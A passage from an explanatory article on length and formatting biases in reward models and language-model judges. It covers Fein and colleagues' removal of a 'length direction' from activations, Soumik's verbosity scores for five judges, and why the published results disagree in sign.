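DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, did no better than chance when the two answers were about equally long. Its accuracy was higher when the correct answer was verbose because it favored long answers, not because it was better at mathematics. If the wrong answer had been the long one, this preference would probably have pushed its accuracy well below 50%.

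The other two models had the opposite problem, a bias against verbose solutions. Since the incorrect answer was the same in both comparisons, AllenAI's model must have scored the verbose correct solution below the short one on at least 25% of the problems. Adding words to a correct solution was often enough to make the model score it below an incorrect one.

Errors in the verbose solutions could produce the same pattern. An eight-billion-parameter model that adds 300 words to a solution may well make a mistake, as in the example with the days of the week. Accurate reward models would give lower scores to solutions with such mistakes and DeBERTa would not, so errors would make only the better models look biased against length. Checking the verbose solutions for errors, and scoring them directly against the short ones, would distinguish the two explanations.

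### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its final layer turns these into a score. The researchers averaged the activations for the verbose correct solutions and subtracted the average for the short ones. They then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $p$ that represents the change from short to verbose.

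They then removed this direction from the activations $h$ of every new response:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

When the final layer is linear, with weights $w$, the new score is

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

Here $p \cdot h$ measures how verbose the response is in the model's representation, and $w \cdot p$ is how much each unit of that adds to the reward. Suppose $p \cdot h$ is 3 for a verbose response and 1 for a short one. If $w \cdot p$ is 0.4, the correction subtracts 1.2 points from the verbose response and 0.4 from the short one, so the short one gains 0.8 points relative to the verbose one. If $w \cdot p$ is −0.4, the verbose response gains 0.8 points instead. The same procedure therefore works whether a model rewards verbosity or penalizes it.

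The correction significantly reduced the length effects in both directions, and accuracy with the short solutions stayed about the same. Fein and colleagues also report that accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly and that the correction carried over to other kinds of data.

The corrected model can only be tested properly on pairs that were not used to compute the direction $p$. On the original pairs, the difference between the two average activations lies entirely along $p$, so removing $p$ makes the averages identical. If the final layer is linear, the mean reward difference on those pairs then becomes exactly zero, even if $p$ captures something other than length.

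The direction may also reflect more than padding. Verbose solutions often explain more steps, so removing the direction would also stop the reward model from rewarding fuller explanations. This does no harm when only the final answer counts, but it could make the model's scores unreliable for answers meant for teaching.

A length penalty is simpler, but the developer has to know how the score changes with length. Fein and colleagues add that developers usually tune such penalties on scores pooled across many prompts. A penalty that removes the overall correlation between score and length can still leave the model scoring longer or shorter answers higher among responses to the same prompt. A retest should therefore compare responses within each prompt, because the policy's training and best-of-several selection depend on that comparison.

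Removing one direction also reduced biases related to expressions of uncertainty and answer order. It worked less well against sycophancy and preferences for particular language models' writing styles.

### Language models as judges

When language models label preference pairs, their own preferences can pass into a reward model. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five language models on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The judges could choose either answer or declare a tie, and Soumik treated a tie as the correct verdict. The verbosity score is

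$$P(\text{prefers the longer}) - P(\text{prefers the shorter})$$

so it runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no overall preference. The last column below gives the two-sided p-value from a sign test if the judge declared no ties. Any ties would make it smaller.

| Judge | Verbosity score | Net pairs for the longer answer | p-value with no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 22 | 0.003 |
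| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 20 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 | 0.48 |

Llama and Gemini Pro clearly preferred the longer answers. Claude's preference for shorter ones is much less certain, because it rests on a net difference of six pairs. If Claude chose the shorter answer six times and declared 44 ties, the p-value would be 0.031, but with 28 choices against 22 there would be little evidence of any preference. (One passage in the paper states that all five judges had negative scores, which contradicts these figures.)

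Soumik also tested the judges on 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off. All five preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o do not simply favour short answers. The result is less informative about Llama and Gemini, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on these pairs.

Preferences for formatting were stronger than those for length. Claude leaned towards shorter answers, but its strongest preference was for Markdown over plain prose, which an audit that only counted words would miss. On pairs with the same content, its score for preferring Markdown was +0.68, compared with +0.76 for Gemini Pro and only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of them.

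Soumik tested these models as evaluators, not as labellers for training data. With no ties, a score of +0.44 means a judge chooses the longer answer in 72% of pairs where neither answer is better. A reward model trained on that judge's labels would learn to reward length directly. All five judges are now older models, so developers should test the model they plan to use.

### Why the results differ in sign

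Curated training data is the most likely reason that some newer reward models penalize verbosity. According to Fein and colleagues, the developers of the Skywork and AllenAI models chose their data to remove the preference for longer answers, and this can overcorrect. In the linear illustration, the weight on length has the same sign as the correlation between length and helpfulness in the data. If developers remove so many pairs in which the longer answer wins that shorter answers win more often, the model will learn a penalty on length.

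The same illustration fits DeBERTa, which preferred long answers and could not recognise correct solutions. But DeBERTa differs from the other four models in age, size, design and training data, so comparing the five models can't show which of these matters most. Training the same model on curated and uncurated versions of one dataset would be a better test of the effect of curation.

A model's age alone doesn't reliably predict whether it prefers longer answers. GPT-4 usually picked the longer answer in Saito and colleagues' tests, and the newer GPT-4o had almost no length preference in Soumik's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer still, strongly preferred longer answers on the same pairs that Soumik gave GPT-4o.

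The value of extra length depends on the task. Another 300 words add little to a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, but they may add something useful to an answer to an open question. This may be why the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tended to score longer chat answers higher, while Fein and colleagues' newer models penalized longer mathematics solutions. The starting length could matter too. If a reward model's score rises up to 200 words and then falls, expanding a 60-word answer to 170 words will raise the score, but expanding a 171-word answer to 477 words may lower it. An audit should therefore report the length of both versions as well as the ratio between them.

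The audits differ most in what they compared. Soumik compared long and short versions directly, Fein and colleagues compared each version with a wrong answer, and Zang and colleagues measured confidence in the right answer after changing the responses. Only the first two give a direction that is easy to interpret. The result for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was −0.382 on one set of chat pairs and 0.420 on another. Its preference could depend on the prompts, or the expansions could have changed the content in different ways. Comparing the model's scores for the long and short versions of each response directly, on both sets, would help show which explanation is right.
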